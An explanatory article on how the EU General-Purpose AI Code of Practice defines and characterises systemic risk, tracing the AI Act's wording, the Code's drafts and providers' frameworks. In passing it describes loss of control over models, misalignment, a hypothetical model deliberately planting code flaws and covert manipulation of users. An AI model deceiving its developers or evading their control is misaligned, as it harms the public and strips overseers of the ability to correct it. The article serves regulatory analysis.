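# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice characterises systemic risk

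## What does the AI Act mean by systemic risk, and why does the Code describe it further?

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It places extra duties on the companies behind the most advanced AI models, and those duties depend on what counts as "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that these companies can sign to show how they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter of 10 July 2025 (the Code) lists in Appendix 1.2 the characteristics for deciding which of a model's risks are systemic. For every risk it identifies as systemic, a company that has signed the Code writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not require these steps for other risks. The often-cited dimensions of novelty, velocity,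 visibility and course of events come from the first draft of November 2024, and the adopted text has a different list.

### Which models the duties cover

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that other companies can integrate into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess does not qualify, however much computation its developer used to train it. A general-purpose model's "provider"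 is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to providers whose models fall into a stricter class. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this is hard to measure directly, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. According to *Recital 111*, this total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision, based on factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access.

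A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on safeguards to make this case, because the Commission considers that a model with strong safeguards still poses systemic risks that need continued assessment. The Commission also expects the level that counts as high-impact to change as capabilities increase.

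*Article 55*, in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, sets out the provider's duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, "including their sources", whether these arise from development, release or use.

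Article 51 determines which general-purpose AI models are classified as having systemic risk, but not which of a model's possible harms the provider must address. That depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk.

### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in a single sentence that relies on the Act's separate definition of "risk". Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Both a remote chance of catastrophe and a likely but milder harm can therefore count as risks. The Act gives no formula for combining probability and severity.

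A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. "Specific" can be read in at least two ways. On the strict reading, the risk exists only because some models have capabilities at the frontier. On the looser reading, such capabilities need only make the risk substantially worse. Even quite modest models can write phishing emails, so the strict reading probably excludes them, but it might include help with finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. The people who led the drafting of the Code leaned towards the strict reading. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code, they called this clause the core of the definition and said they had drafted for only about 5 to 15 providers. They also asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the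 frontier of capabilities.

Taken literally, "most advanced" sets a standard that moves as models improve. A capability that was high-impact in 2025 may be ordinary a year or two later, and a risk tied to it could then drop out of the definition just as many more models acquire the capability.

Next, the risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". The market comes first because the Act is legally a measure for the EU's internal market, and the first purpose listed in Article 1 is to improve how that market functions. The definition includes harm to people as one reason why the impact on the market is significant. Article 3 does not specify how large an impact must be to count as significant, nor does it define "significant impact", "reach" or "value chain".

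The impact can arise in two ways. The first is "due to their reach". "Their" is plural, so it must refer to the capabilities or the models rather than the "risk", and models is the more natural reading because recital 111 refers to a model's reach. Popularity alone doesn't make a model a systemic risk, because the word "risk" already requires some harm. The second way is through harm to any of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The harm can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable". Because foreseeable effects count, a provider cannot wait until the harm has happened.

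The Act treats reach differently in Article 3(65) and recital 111. Under the article, every systemic risk must be linked to capabilities, and reach is just one way of meeting the market condition. Under the recital, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant market impact due to its reach. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology while the Code was still being drafted, takes the same view as the recital. The recital is about classifying models and the definition is about risks, which explains most of the conflict but not all of it. If the Commission designated a model purely for its enormous user base, the provider would owe duties about risks "specific to" capabilities that the model might not have. By contrast, the Commission's guidelines for providers who contest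 the presumption say that a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risks, because such risks are specific to those capabilities.

The definition ends with the phrase "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's provider to the firms that build products on the model, and then to their customers. If a model tends to write code with a particular security hole, and two hundred firms build the model into their programming tools, the hole spreads to software written with those tools. The grammar of the definition leaves it unclear what is propagated, and allows three readings.

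- If it is the negative effects, which stand closest in the sentence, the clause restricts only the second of the two routes. A risk that qualifies through reach would not have to propagate at all.
- If it is the impact on the market, both routes are subject to the clause.
- If it is the risk, then it might be enough that the hazard gets passed along (the flawed model sitting inside two hundred products), before any impact has followed.

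The Code's drafters chose the second candidate. The third item in their restatement of the definition (Appendix 1.2.1) begins "Said impact can be propagated". This choice is sensible and gives a provider something definite to check, but it cannot settle the law, because under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of a term they define.

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Recitals are the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law; they guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own. The recital also lists risks that international approaches have identified so far: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control over models, models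 that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, and disinformation. It ends with the possibility that one event could set off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city. The list is useful but mixes very different kinds of things, since an accident is a harm, self-replication is something a model might do, and a chain reaction is a way for harm to unfold. Some entries, such as bias, also fit poorly with a definition confined to frontier capabilities.

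Later guidance and amendments have not clarified the wording. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 repeat the definition and paraphrase it as covering risks specific to the most advanced models, without specifying what propagates. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first formal set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the wording of the definitions of risk, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk is unchanged. The 10^25 presumption is also unchanged in the consolidated text of that date, although the Code's chairs had warned in 2025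 that it could soon cover hundreds of models.

### Type, nature and source

The legislators expected providers to have more to work from than the definition in Article 3(65). Under Article 56, codes of practice should cover the identification of the type and nature of systemic risks, including their sources where appropriate. Recital 116 also refers to type, nature and sources, and describes them as parts of a "risk taxonomy". Neither provision explains these three terms, and the Code has a separate appendix for each.

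Suppose a model can help criminals break into hospital computer networks. The *type* of a risk is what it harms, here public health. The Code's five types are the five interests from the definition. The *nature* of a risk is what the risk is like. An attack of this kind, for example, might spread through dozens of hospitals before anyone could repair the flaw it exploits. The *source* is what gives rise to the risk, here the model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Code also counts as sources a model's tendencies, such as a disposition to deceive, and its circumstances, such as how easily a user can remove its safeguards.

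A risk's type and source are not enough to show whether it is systemic. A chatbot's wrong answer about one patient's medicine is a risk to health, but few people would call it systemic unless the same error was reaching patients everywhere. Similarly, the Code lists the ability to use software tools as a source of systemic risk, but a model can use tools without endangering society. The judgement therefore depends mostly on the risk's nature, for which the Code lists three essential characteristics, taken from the Act's definition, and six contributing ones that help a provider decide.

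### What signing the Code does

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code rather than write it itself. The title page of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists three chairs (Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake) and six vice-chairs. They worked for nine months, through several rounds of comments from providers, civil society and other experts.

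Signing the Code is voluntary. If a provider signs a code assessed as adequate, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the provider adheres to it, and may count the commitments in the provider's favour when setting a fine. A provider that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. The Code states in its objectives, however, that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The binding duty is in Article 55, so a signatory that worked through Appendix 1.2 in good faith but missed a risk within Article 3(65) could, at least in principle, be in breach of the Act. Harmonised European standards, which are to replace the Code eventually, will give stronger protection because a provider that meets them has a legal presumption of conformity.

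The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, the Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to mitigate a risk or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus postponed a large part of the Act, but according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the delay concerns "high-risk AI systems", a separate category. In its answers to common questions about the new powers, the Commission wrote that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and that the AI Office had been holding technical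 talks with providers since the previous year.

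## Which characteristics does the adopted Code list, and how does a provider use them?

Every signatory must assess four specified risks regardless of the nine characteristics in Appendix 1.2. The characteristics matter for all other risks, such as large-scale discrimination, damage to public mental health or widespread software failure.

### The essential characteristics

Samwald and colleagues, who led the drafting, split the definition in Article 3(65) into three conditions.

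1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. This repeats the Act's opening words almost exactly.
2. The risk has a significant impact on the Union market. Appendix 1.2 leaves out the two ways in which such an impact can arise and refers the reader back to the Act for them.
3. "Said impact" can be propagated at scale across the value chain. This is the last clause of the definition, in the drafters' reading of it.

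A risk that lacks any one of the essential characteristics falls outside the legal definition. Appendix 1.2 does not state this rule outright, but the word "essential" strongly implies it.

### The contributing characteristics

The Code describes each of the six in a sentence, without examples. The cases here are illustrations.

- *Capability-dependent*: the risk grows as models become more capable, or appears only at the frontier. A model that recites textbook biology gives a would-be poisoner very little. A model that can work out why a laboratory culture keeps dying gives much more.
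- *Reach-dependent*: the risk grows with the model's reach. A slight political slant in a chatbot's answers hardly matters among a thousand users, but it might among a hundred million in an election year.
- *High velocity*: the harm can arrive faster than the countermeasures. Attackers use a model to find a flaw in a common email server and exploit it the same night, while the manufacturer needs a week to issue a repair.
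- *Compounding or cascading*: the risk can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction. An attack that shuts down a regional power grid also stops water pumps and card payments.
- *Difficult or impossible to reverse*: the damage is permanent, or undoing it takes extraordinary effort, resources or time. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading.
- *Asymmetric impact*: a few actors or events cause harm out of proportion to their number. Two people with a capable model could run a telephone fraud against a million pensioners, which once took a large call centre.

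Capability-dependence is weaker than the essential condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk from phishing emails, for example, is capability-dependent, because the emails get more convincing as models improve, but it is probably not specific to high-impact capabilities.

The Code assigns no weights or scores to the six characteristics and sets no minimum number that a risk must have. It also doesn't define "rapidly" or "a small number". One sensible approach is to treat the characteristics as evidence about the essential conditions. Capability-dependence helps show whether a risk is specific to the frontier, and reach-dependence helps show whether its impact can spread. The other four mostly relate to how large the impact would be. On this reading, having all six would not be enough to make a risk systemic, and a risk with only one or two could still qualify.

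Recital (i) of the Code supports this approach. Under this recital, signatories in doubt interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Without the recital's reference to probability, a fast, irreversible and cascading event would rate highly on the list even if almost nobody considered it possible, because none of the nine characteristics mentions probability.

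Providers can also consider characteristics that Appendix 1.2 does not mention, because Measure 2.1 calls for providers to analyse relevant characteristics "such as" a risk's nature and sources.

### How a provider selects the risks

Under Measure 2.1, a provider first lists the risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic. It works from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the public interests in the Act's definition. The appendix adds examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. A provider must consider these harms at this stage but need not conclude that any of them is systemic.

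The provider must also consider three kinds of information: general research and forecasts, evidence about its own and similar models (including past incidents and near misses), and anything relevant that the AI Office has communicated. The AI Office can therefore make providers consider a risk without amending the Code. Under Recital (g), providers should also extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends, so a model's small user base today does not show that its reach will stay small.

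Next, the provider uses the nine characteristics to analyse the nature of each candidate risk, and Appendix 1.3 to analyse its sources. It then decides which candidates are systemic.

To these it adds the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4:

- *chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons significantly easier to build;
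- *loss of control*: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- *cyber offence*: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- *harmful manipulation*: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

According to Appendix 1.4, the drafters chose these four risks after considering the characteristics in Appendix 1.2, but the appendix does not show which characteristics each risk has. A provider cannot change that choice. If it believes its model poses no danger of loss of control, it must still assess that risk, though it can reach that conclusion in its risk estimate. A provider uses the characteristics only to decide whether to add further risks to the four.

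### What follows from identification

For every risk on the final list, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could occur (Measure 2.2). It gathers outside information, tests the model, and traces the pathways from the model to the harm. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a single grade such as "moderate", a position in a matrix ("unlikely" but "high" impact), or a percentage range for probability with a range of damage in euros.

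Measure 4.1 requires the provider to set criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. These are normally tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, contains a sample tier for cyber offence. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

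A provider must use tiers for the four specified risks. For a risk it has added itself, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This makes it easier to add a risk that nobody yet knows how to test for, such as a gradual concentration of economic power.

The provider applies its criteria with a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users can get around safeguards. It judges each risk separately and then the overall risk. If the result is unacceptable, the provider must not proceed. It must restrict or withdraw the model where necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment, starting with risk identification.

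The provider reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report describes how the provider identified its systemic risks and compares each risk with and without safeguards. It also includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The Measure does not expressly require the provider to list rejected candidates and explain why it rejected them. The AI Office can ask for this information, because Measure 10.1 obliges signatories to keep track of their key decisions, but the public sees at most a summary. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, that providers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions.

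A provider may reconsider a rejected candidate when it repeats the full process. It does this when it has grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a material change in how people use the model. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### An illustrative case: one flaw in many firms' software

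Suppose a leading model writes much of the code at several thousand European firms. It often omits the same step when it writes the code that checks whether a user has logged in. The software works and passes ordinary tests. No one has exploited the gap yet, but an attacker who discovers it in one product can look for it in all the others.

This risk is a candidate under public security, and its sources in Appendix 1.3 would include unreliable performance and the number of business users. None of the four specified risks clearly covers it. Cyber offence comes closest, but the Code's examples there concern models that help attackers, for instance by finding flaws or writing software to exploit them. The provider therefore uses the nine characteristics to determine whether it must treat the risk as systemic.

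| Characteristic | Does the coding flaw have it? |
|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities (essential) | Contestable. Weaker models also write insecure code. |
| Significant impact on the Union market (essential) | Probably, if the firms include banks, hospitals or utilities. |
| Impact can propagate across the value chain (essential) | Yes. Harm can spread through the firms' products to their customers. |
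| Capability-dependent | Contestable. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but firms also check them less. |
| Reach-dependent | Yes. Each additional firm adds more flawed software. |
| High velocity | Contestable. The flaw spreads over months, but attacks could follow within days of its discovery. |
| Compounding or cascading | Probably, if the firms rely on one another's products. |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Probably. Each firm must find and repair its own code, and nobody can recover the secrecy of stolen data. |
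| Asymmetric impact | Yes. One attacker could harm thousands of firms. |

The contributing characteristics mostly suggest that the flaw is a systemic risk, but the outcome depends on the first essential characteristic. The flaw probably doesn't meet it on the strict reading of "specific", which the Code's chairs favoured, because any popular coding model could have the same flaw. A provider could reply that firms hand over so much code, with so little review, only because the model is among the most capable. That reply is probably enough on the looser reading, which requires only that frontier capabilities make a risk substantially worse. Two careful providers could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and only the one that found a systemic risk would go on to write scenarios, run tests and set acceptance criteria for the flaw.

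The disagreement about velocity has a different cause. The Code's test for velocity is whether a risk can "materialise rapidly", but the Code does not specify whether this happens when the model writes the flawed code or when someone exploits it. The Act defines risk in terms of harm, which supports the second reading, since the flaw harms nobody until someone exploits it.

The answer would change if the model planted the flaw on purpose. That would point to misalignment and deception, which the Code lists under loss of control, and the provider would have to assess it regardless of the nine characteristics.

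### Use in practice

METR's template, written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code, follows Appendix 1.2 closely. The developer always selects the four specified risks, then chooses others partly by "velocity, remediability, cascade potential, and asymmetric impact", which correspond to four of the six contributing characteristics. The template covers the other two, capability and reach, in separate questions about whether a risk stems from the model's advanced capabilities and how many users the model has. The developer also undertakes to publish its reasons for including or excluding particular risks, which Measure 7.3 does not expressly require. The template does not identify a fifth risk, and METR (2025) kept the same four primary categories in a November 2025 revision.

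OpenAI, a signatory, makes less use of the list in its public framework. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 as both its public summary under the Code and its framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. The document names none of the nine characteristics as criteria for selecting risks. It describes a "holistic risk assessment process" and defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Neither figure appears in the Code. A harm like the coding flaw might consist of thousands of separate break-ins and so may not count as a "single incident", although the definition does not exclude other kinds of severe harm.

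On this basis, OpenAI currently addresses only the four specified risks. It estimates probability and severity for three of them. For harmful manipulation, it calls its approach "exploratory" and sets out no tiers, arguing that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This seems inconsistent with Measures 3.4 and 4.1, which require an estimate and tiers for all four. The fuller framework that OpenAI submits to the AI Office may contain more on manipulation and on how the company selected its risks. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), dated 31 July, describes how the company's practices align with the Code. It does not mention the characteristics or a further systemic risk either.

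Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a provider will publish its risk assessments. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). That complaint concerned Californian law.

OpenAI has a more explicit test for choosing risks in a separate document that it wrote for its own purposes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability most closely if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

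1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests can follow the capabilities that could lead to the harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. *Net new*: the outcome was not achievable, at that scale or cost or by that kind of actor, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
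5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

The last criterion resembles the Code's characteristics of high velocity and irreversibility. OpenAI requires a risk to have at least one of the two, but under the Code a slow and reversible risk can still be systemic. "Net new" resembles the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Act defines those capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day, whereas OpenAI uses a roughly fixed date as its baseline, so a risk still counts as new after many models acquire the capability behind it.

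The two approaches differ most on measurability. OpenAI places a risk in its most closely tracked group only once it can test for that risk. The Code requires measurable tiers only after the provider has identified a risk, and under recital (g) precaution is especially important where the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. OpenAI's criteria also have no direct counterpart to reach, cascades or asymmetry.

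These differences affect which risks are selected. OpenAI's own test selected biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It placed nuclear and radiological capabilities in a lower category for further research, and manipulation in neither group. OpenAI's framework under the Code covers manipulation as well as nuclear and radiological capabilities, so the fixed list in Appendix 1.4 added risks that OpenAI had not prioritised under its own criteria.

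The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information about their compliance on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Article 55 requires them to assess systemic risks, so the questions could extend to how a provider chose those risks. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the requests only by subject (cybersecurity, safety and copyright) and did not name the companies. Neither description refers to the characteristics or to a fifth risk.

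Official guidance on the list may still come. The AI Office and the Code's signatories meet in a taskforce to discuss how to implement the Code, and they discussed the Safety and Security chapter on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Commission has also started to publish reports on individual parts of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), released on 28 October, analyses the wording, context and purpose of Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. The Commission appears not to have published a similar report on Commitment 2, which covers how to identify systemic risks, by early December 2026.

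## What were novelty, velocity, visibility and course of events, and what became of them?

Three drafts preceded the adopted Code, and the first had a different way of describing what a systemic risk is like. The drafters released the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November 2024. Its Measure 6.2 lists eight dimensions of a risk, with example values for each:

- *Origin*: whether the risk comes from what the model can do or from how the provider distributes it.
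- *Actor*: who drives the risk, which may be a state, a group, one person, an AI agent acting autonomously, or nobody in particular.
- *Intent*: whether anyone means to cause the harm. Unintentional risks include misalignment, where a model pursues something its developers did not want.
- *Novelty*: whether the risk is precedented or unprecedented.
- *Probability-severity ratio*: likely but minor, unlikely but grave, or of "high expected impact".
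- *Velocity*: how fast the risk materialises, with the values gradual, sudden and continuously changing.
- *Visibility*: whether the risk is overt or covert as it materialises.
- *Course of events*: how the harm unfolds, which can be linear, recursive, compound or cascading.

The values are not mutually exclusive, so a risk could be gradual at first and sudden later. The draft says these attributes influence how a provider may assess and mitigate a risk. It does not explain how or give cases, so the examples below are illustrations.

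### How the dimensions affect assessment and mitigation

The origin of a risk suggests whether a provider should change the model or restrict access to it. The actor determines how much skill and money a tester should assume, since a lone amateur needs much more help from a model than an intelligence service does. Intent matters because a filter that blocks malicious requests does not prevent honest mistakes. The probability-severity "ratio" is really a combination of the two. A provider can measure a frequent, minor harm from ordinary use but has to estimate a rare catastrophe by other means.

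*Novelty* affects what evidence is available. Criminals have sent fraudulent emails for decades, so a provider can start from police statistics and known techniques and ask how much its model adds. No known pandemic has come from a deliberately engineered virus, so for that risk the provider has to rely on scenarios, expert judgement and tests that only approximate the real thing, and it should leave a wider margin for error. The draft does not specify what has to be new. Pandemics have happened before, but an untrained person has never started one with a chatbot's help, so a provider could classify this risk as novel or as familiar.

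*Velocity* affects when safeguards have to work. If doctors slowly lose the ability to make diagnoses that they now leave to a model, a provider can watch for this after release and correct it, but only if someone measured the doctors' skills beforehand, because the decline will be too gradual to notice from month to month. A sudden harm leaves no time for correction, so the safeguards have to be in place at release, along with a plan for cutting off access within hours. The value "continuously changing" is less clear, but it might fit a hacking campaign in which attackers and defenders keep adapting. An estimate of that risk made in March could be wrong by June, so the provider would have to repeat it often.

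*Visibility* affects whether anyone notices the harm. Staff know at once when ransomware locks a hospital's computers, but when a model nudges millions of users towards one political party, possibly none of them can tell. An absence of complaints is fairly good evidence that little overt harm has occurred, but it is almost worthless for covert harm, which the provider has to look for, for instance by sampling conversations or comparing users' opinions with those of non-users. The dimension covers only the period while the risk materialises, so a harm that nobody predicted is still overt if everyone can see it happening. The draft also doesn't specify who has to be able to see the harm, so it is unclear how to classify a fraud that its victims may not suspect but that is evident from the provider's logs.

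*Course of events* affects where a provider can interrupt the harm:

- In a *linear* course, one step leads to the next. A model supplies a recipe, someone makes the poison, and people die. Breaking any link prevents the harm.
- A *recursive* course is a feedback loop. A company uses a model to build a better model, which then helps to build the next. The rate of growth matters more here than the present size of the effect, and early intervention is much easier than late.
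- The draft does not define *compound*. In risk research the word usually means that several events together do more harm than they would separately, as when false rumours spread during a cyber-attack on emergency telephone lines. A provider that tests for each risk alone will miss this.
- In a *cascading* course, or chain reaction, one failure causes another elsewhere. A bank's payments stop, so shops cannot pay suppliers, and deliveries stop too. Much of the protection, such as backup systems, is outside the provider's control.

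### Describing a risk versus selecting it

None of these dimensions determined whether a risk was systemic. Instead, Measure 6.1 of the first draft set out a fixed list of six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Providers could add others, but the draft gave no criteria for doing so. Among their open questions, the drafters asked readers which criteria should define a systemic risk.

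Every risk has some velocity. Under the first draft, a harm that takes ten years to unfold has the value "gradual", which counts neither for nor against the risk being systemic. Under the adopted list, a risk either has high velocity or lacks it, and having it strengthens the case that the risk is systemic. The contrast is imperfect because "high expected impact" is hardly a neutral value, and Measure 8.1 of the first draft allowed providers to refer to other parts of the taxonomy when choosing risks. But a provider could fill in all eight of the first draft's dimensions and still not know whether its risk was systemic.

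Summaries can obscure this difference. For example, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote that the nature of systemic risk "includes" the actor, velocity, visibility and the way the risk plays out, which a reader could easily mistake for a set of tests.

The coding flaw from the previous section, where a leading model omits the same login check at several thousand firms, would have these values:

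- *Origin*: both, since the flaw comes from a weakness in what the model can do and spreads through its wide distribution.
- *Actor*: none while the flaw spreads, then whoever exploits it.
- *Intent*: unintentional, until an attack.
- *Novelty*: partly precedented. Flaws in shared software have exposed thousands of firms before, but there one repaired component could protect them all. Here each firm has its own copy of the mistake.
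- *Probability-severity ratio*: probably high expected impact, because someone is likely to find the flaw eventually.
- *Velocity*: gradual as the flaw spreads, sudden once attacks begin.
- *Visibility*: covert.
- *Course of events*: cascading if the firms rely on one another, and recursive if developers train later models on the flawed code.

The adopted characteristics cover the possible speed of an attack and the chain reaction, but not the fact that the harm is hidden. That may be the most useful thing to know about this risk, because a provider that waits for reports will learn of the flaw from the first attack. The adopted characteristics also omit that the flaw is unintended, which shows that blocking malicious users of the model would not remove it. A provider may still take both facts into account, but nothing in Appendix 1.2 prompts it to.

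### How the dimensions became criteria

The AI Office put the drafters' open question to participants in a survey on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and limited replies to 500 characters. It also asked them to rate Measure 6.2 on a scale from "removed in its entirety" to close to where it needed to be. The survey closed on 28 November with 354 responses. The second draft followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

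The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced the eight dimensions with a list of "considerations". The drafters had used these considerations to choose the risks on their fixed list, and they encouraged providers to use them to find more. Some came from the Act's definition: whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and whether it has a significant impact. Four others concerned the nature of the risk, namely high velocity, compounding or cascading effects, irreversibility and asymmetric impact. Velocity and course of events survived in part. Irreversibility and asymmetric impact were new, although asymmetric impact covers some of the old question about actors.

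The second draft also had three practice-oriented considerations:

- *Coverage*: major international documents, such as the OECD's work on AI risks or the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, sufficiently recognise the risk.
- *Assessability*: methods for assessing the risk exist or could reasonably be developed, and the model's provider is in a position to use them.
- *Established practice*: providers, scientists or others have already shown that they can assess some aspects of the risk.

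The first draft recorded a risk's novelty without judging it. The second draft's use of coverage and established practice put unprecedented risks at a disadvantage, because few international documents would mention them and few people would have tested for them. However, its recital on the precautionary principle would tend to help such risks, since it gave special weight to risks for which the scientific data were still inadequate.

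The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The drafters removed the practice-oriented considerations because these might change and might depend on each signatory's circumstances. That left six considerations in Appendix 1.3 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025):

1. specific to advanced capabilities;
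2. significant impact;
3. high velocity;
4. compounding or cascading;
5. difficult or impossible to reverse;
6. asymmetric impact.

The six items stood in a single list but did not have equal force. Measure II.3.1 required a provider to consider the list "as appropriate" and select any further systemic risk that was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The first item, specificity to those capabilities, was therefore already a strict condition, while the others only informed the choice. This choice also mattered more than before, because the third draft removed large-scale discrimination from the fixed list, where both earlier drafts had included it. A provider would now have to assess that risk only if it selected it this way.

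For the adopted text, Samwald and colleagues separated the essential characteristics from the contributing ones and added capability-dependence and reach-dependence. They also included the Act's condition that the impact can propagate across the value chain, which was missing from the lists in the second and third drafts. They did not restore the practice-oriented tests. A trace of "coverage" remains in Appendix 1.4, where the drafters took international approaches into account when choosing the four specified risks.

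A smaller change of wording is relevant to the uncertainty about velocity in the coding-flaw example. The second and third drafts referred to "resulting harm" that could materialise rapidly, while the adopted text refers to "the risk" materialising rapidly. Under the older wording, the speed of an attack would clearly have counted, and the slow spread of the flaw would not. The drafters may have changed the phrase only to match the entries around it, in which case the drafts support judging velocity by how fast the harm occurs. But they could also have intended to change the meaning.

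### What is left of the eight dimensions

The drafters did not publish a mapping from the old dimensions to the adopted text, so the matches in this table are interpretations of the texts, and some are approximate.

| First-draft dimension | Nearest trace in the adopted Code | How much survives |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Appendix 1.3, which includes model capabilities and distribution strategies among the sources of risk | Nearly all |
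| Actor(s) driving the risk | The number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors (Appendix 1.3); asymmetric impact; the threat actors a provider must protect its model against (Measure 6.1) | Much, but scattered |
| Intent | Misalignment with human intent (Appendix 1.3); the mention of both "attacks or accidents" under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Some |
| Novelty | Precaution where data are lacking (recital (g)); open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour (Measure 3.2) | Little |
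| Probability-severity ratio | The estimate of probability and severity (Measure 3.4) | Nearly all, but after selection |
| Velocity | High velocity (Appendix 1.2.2) | The fast end only |
| Visibility | Influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect, under harmful manipulation (Appendix 1.4) | One kind of risk |
| Course of events | Compounding or cascading (Appendix 1.2.2) | Two of the four values |

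Feedback loops are the main item dropped from "course of events". The first draft listed them as both a course of events and a source of risk, but the adopted lists of characteristics and sources do not mention them. The adopted sources do include a model's capabilities to improve itself and to automate AI research, which are the feedback loops that most concern AI safety researchers.

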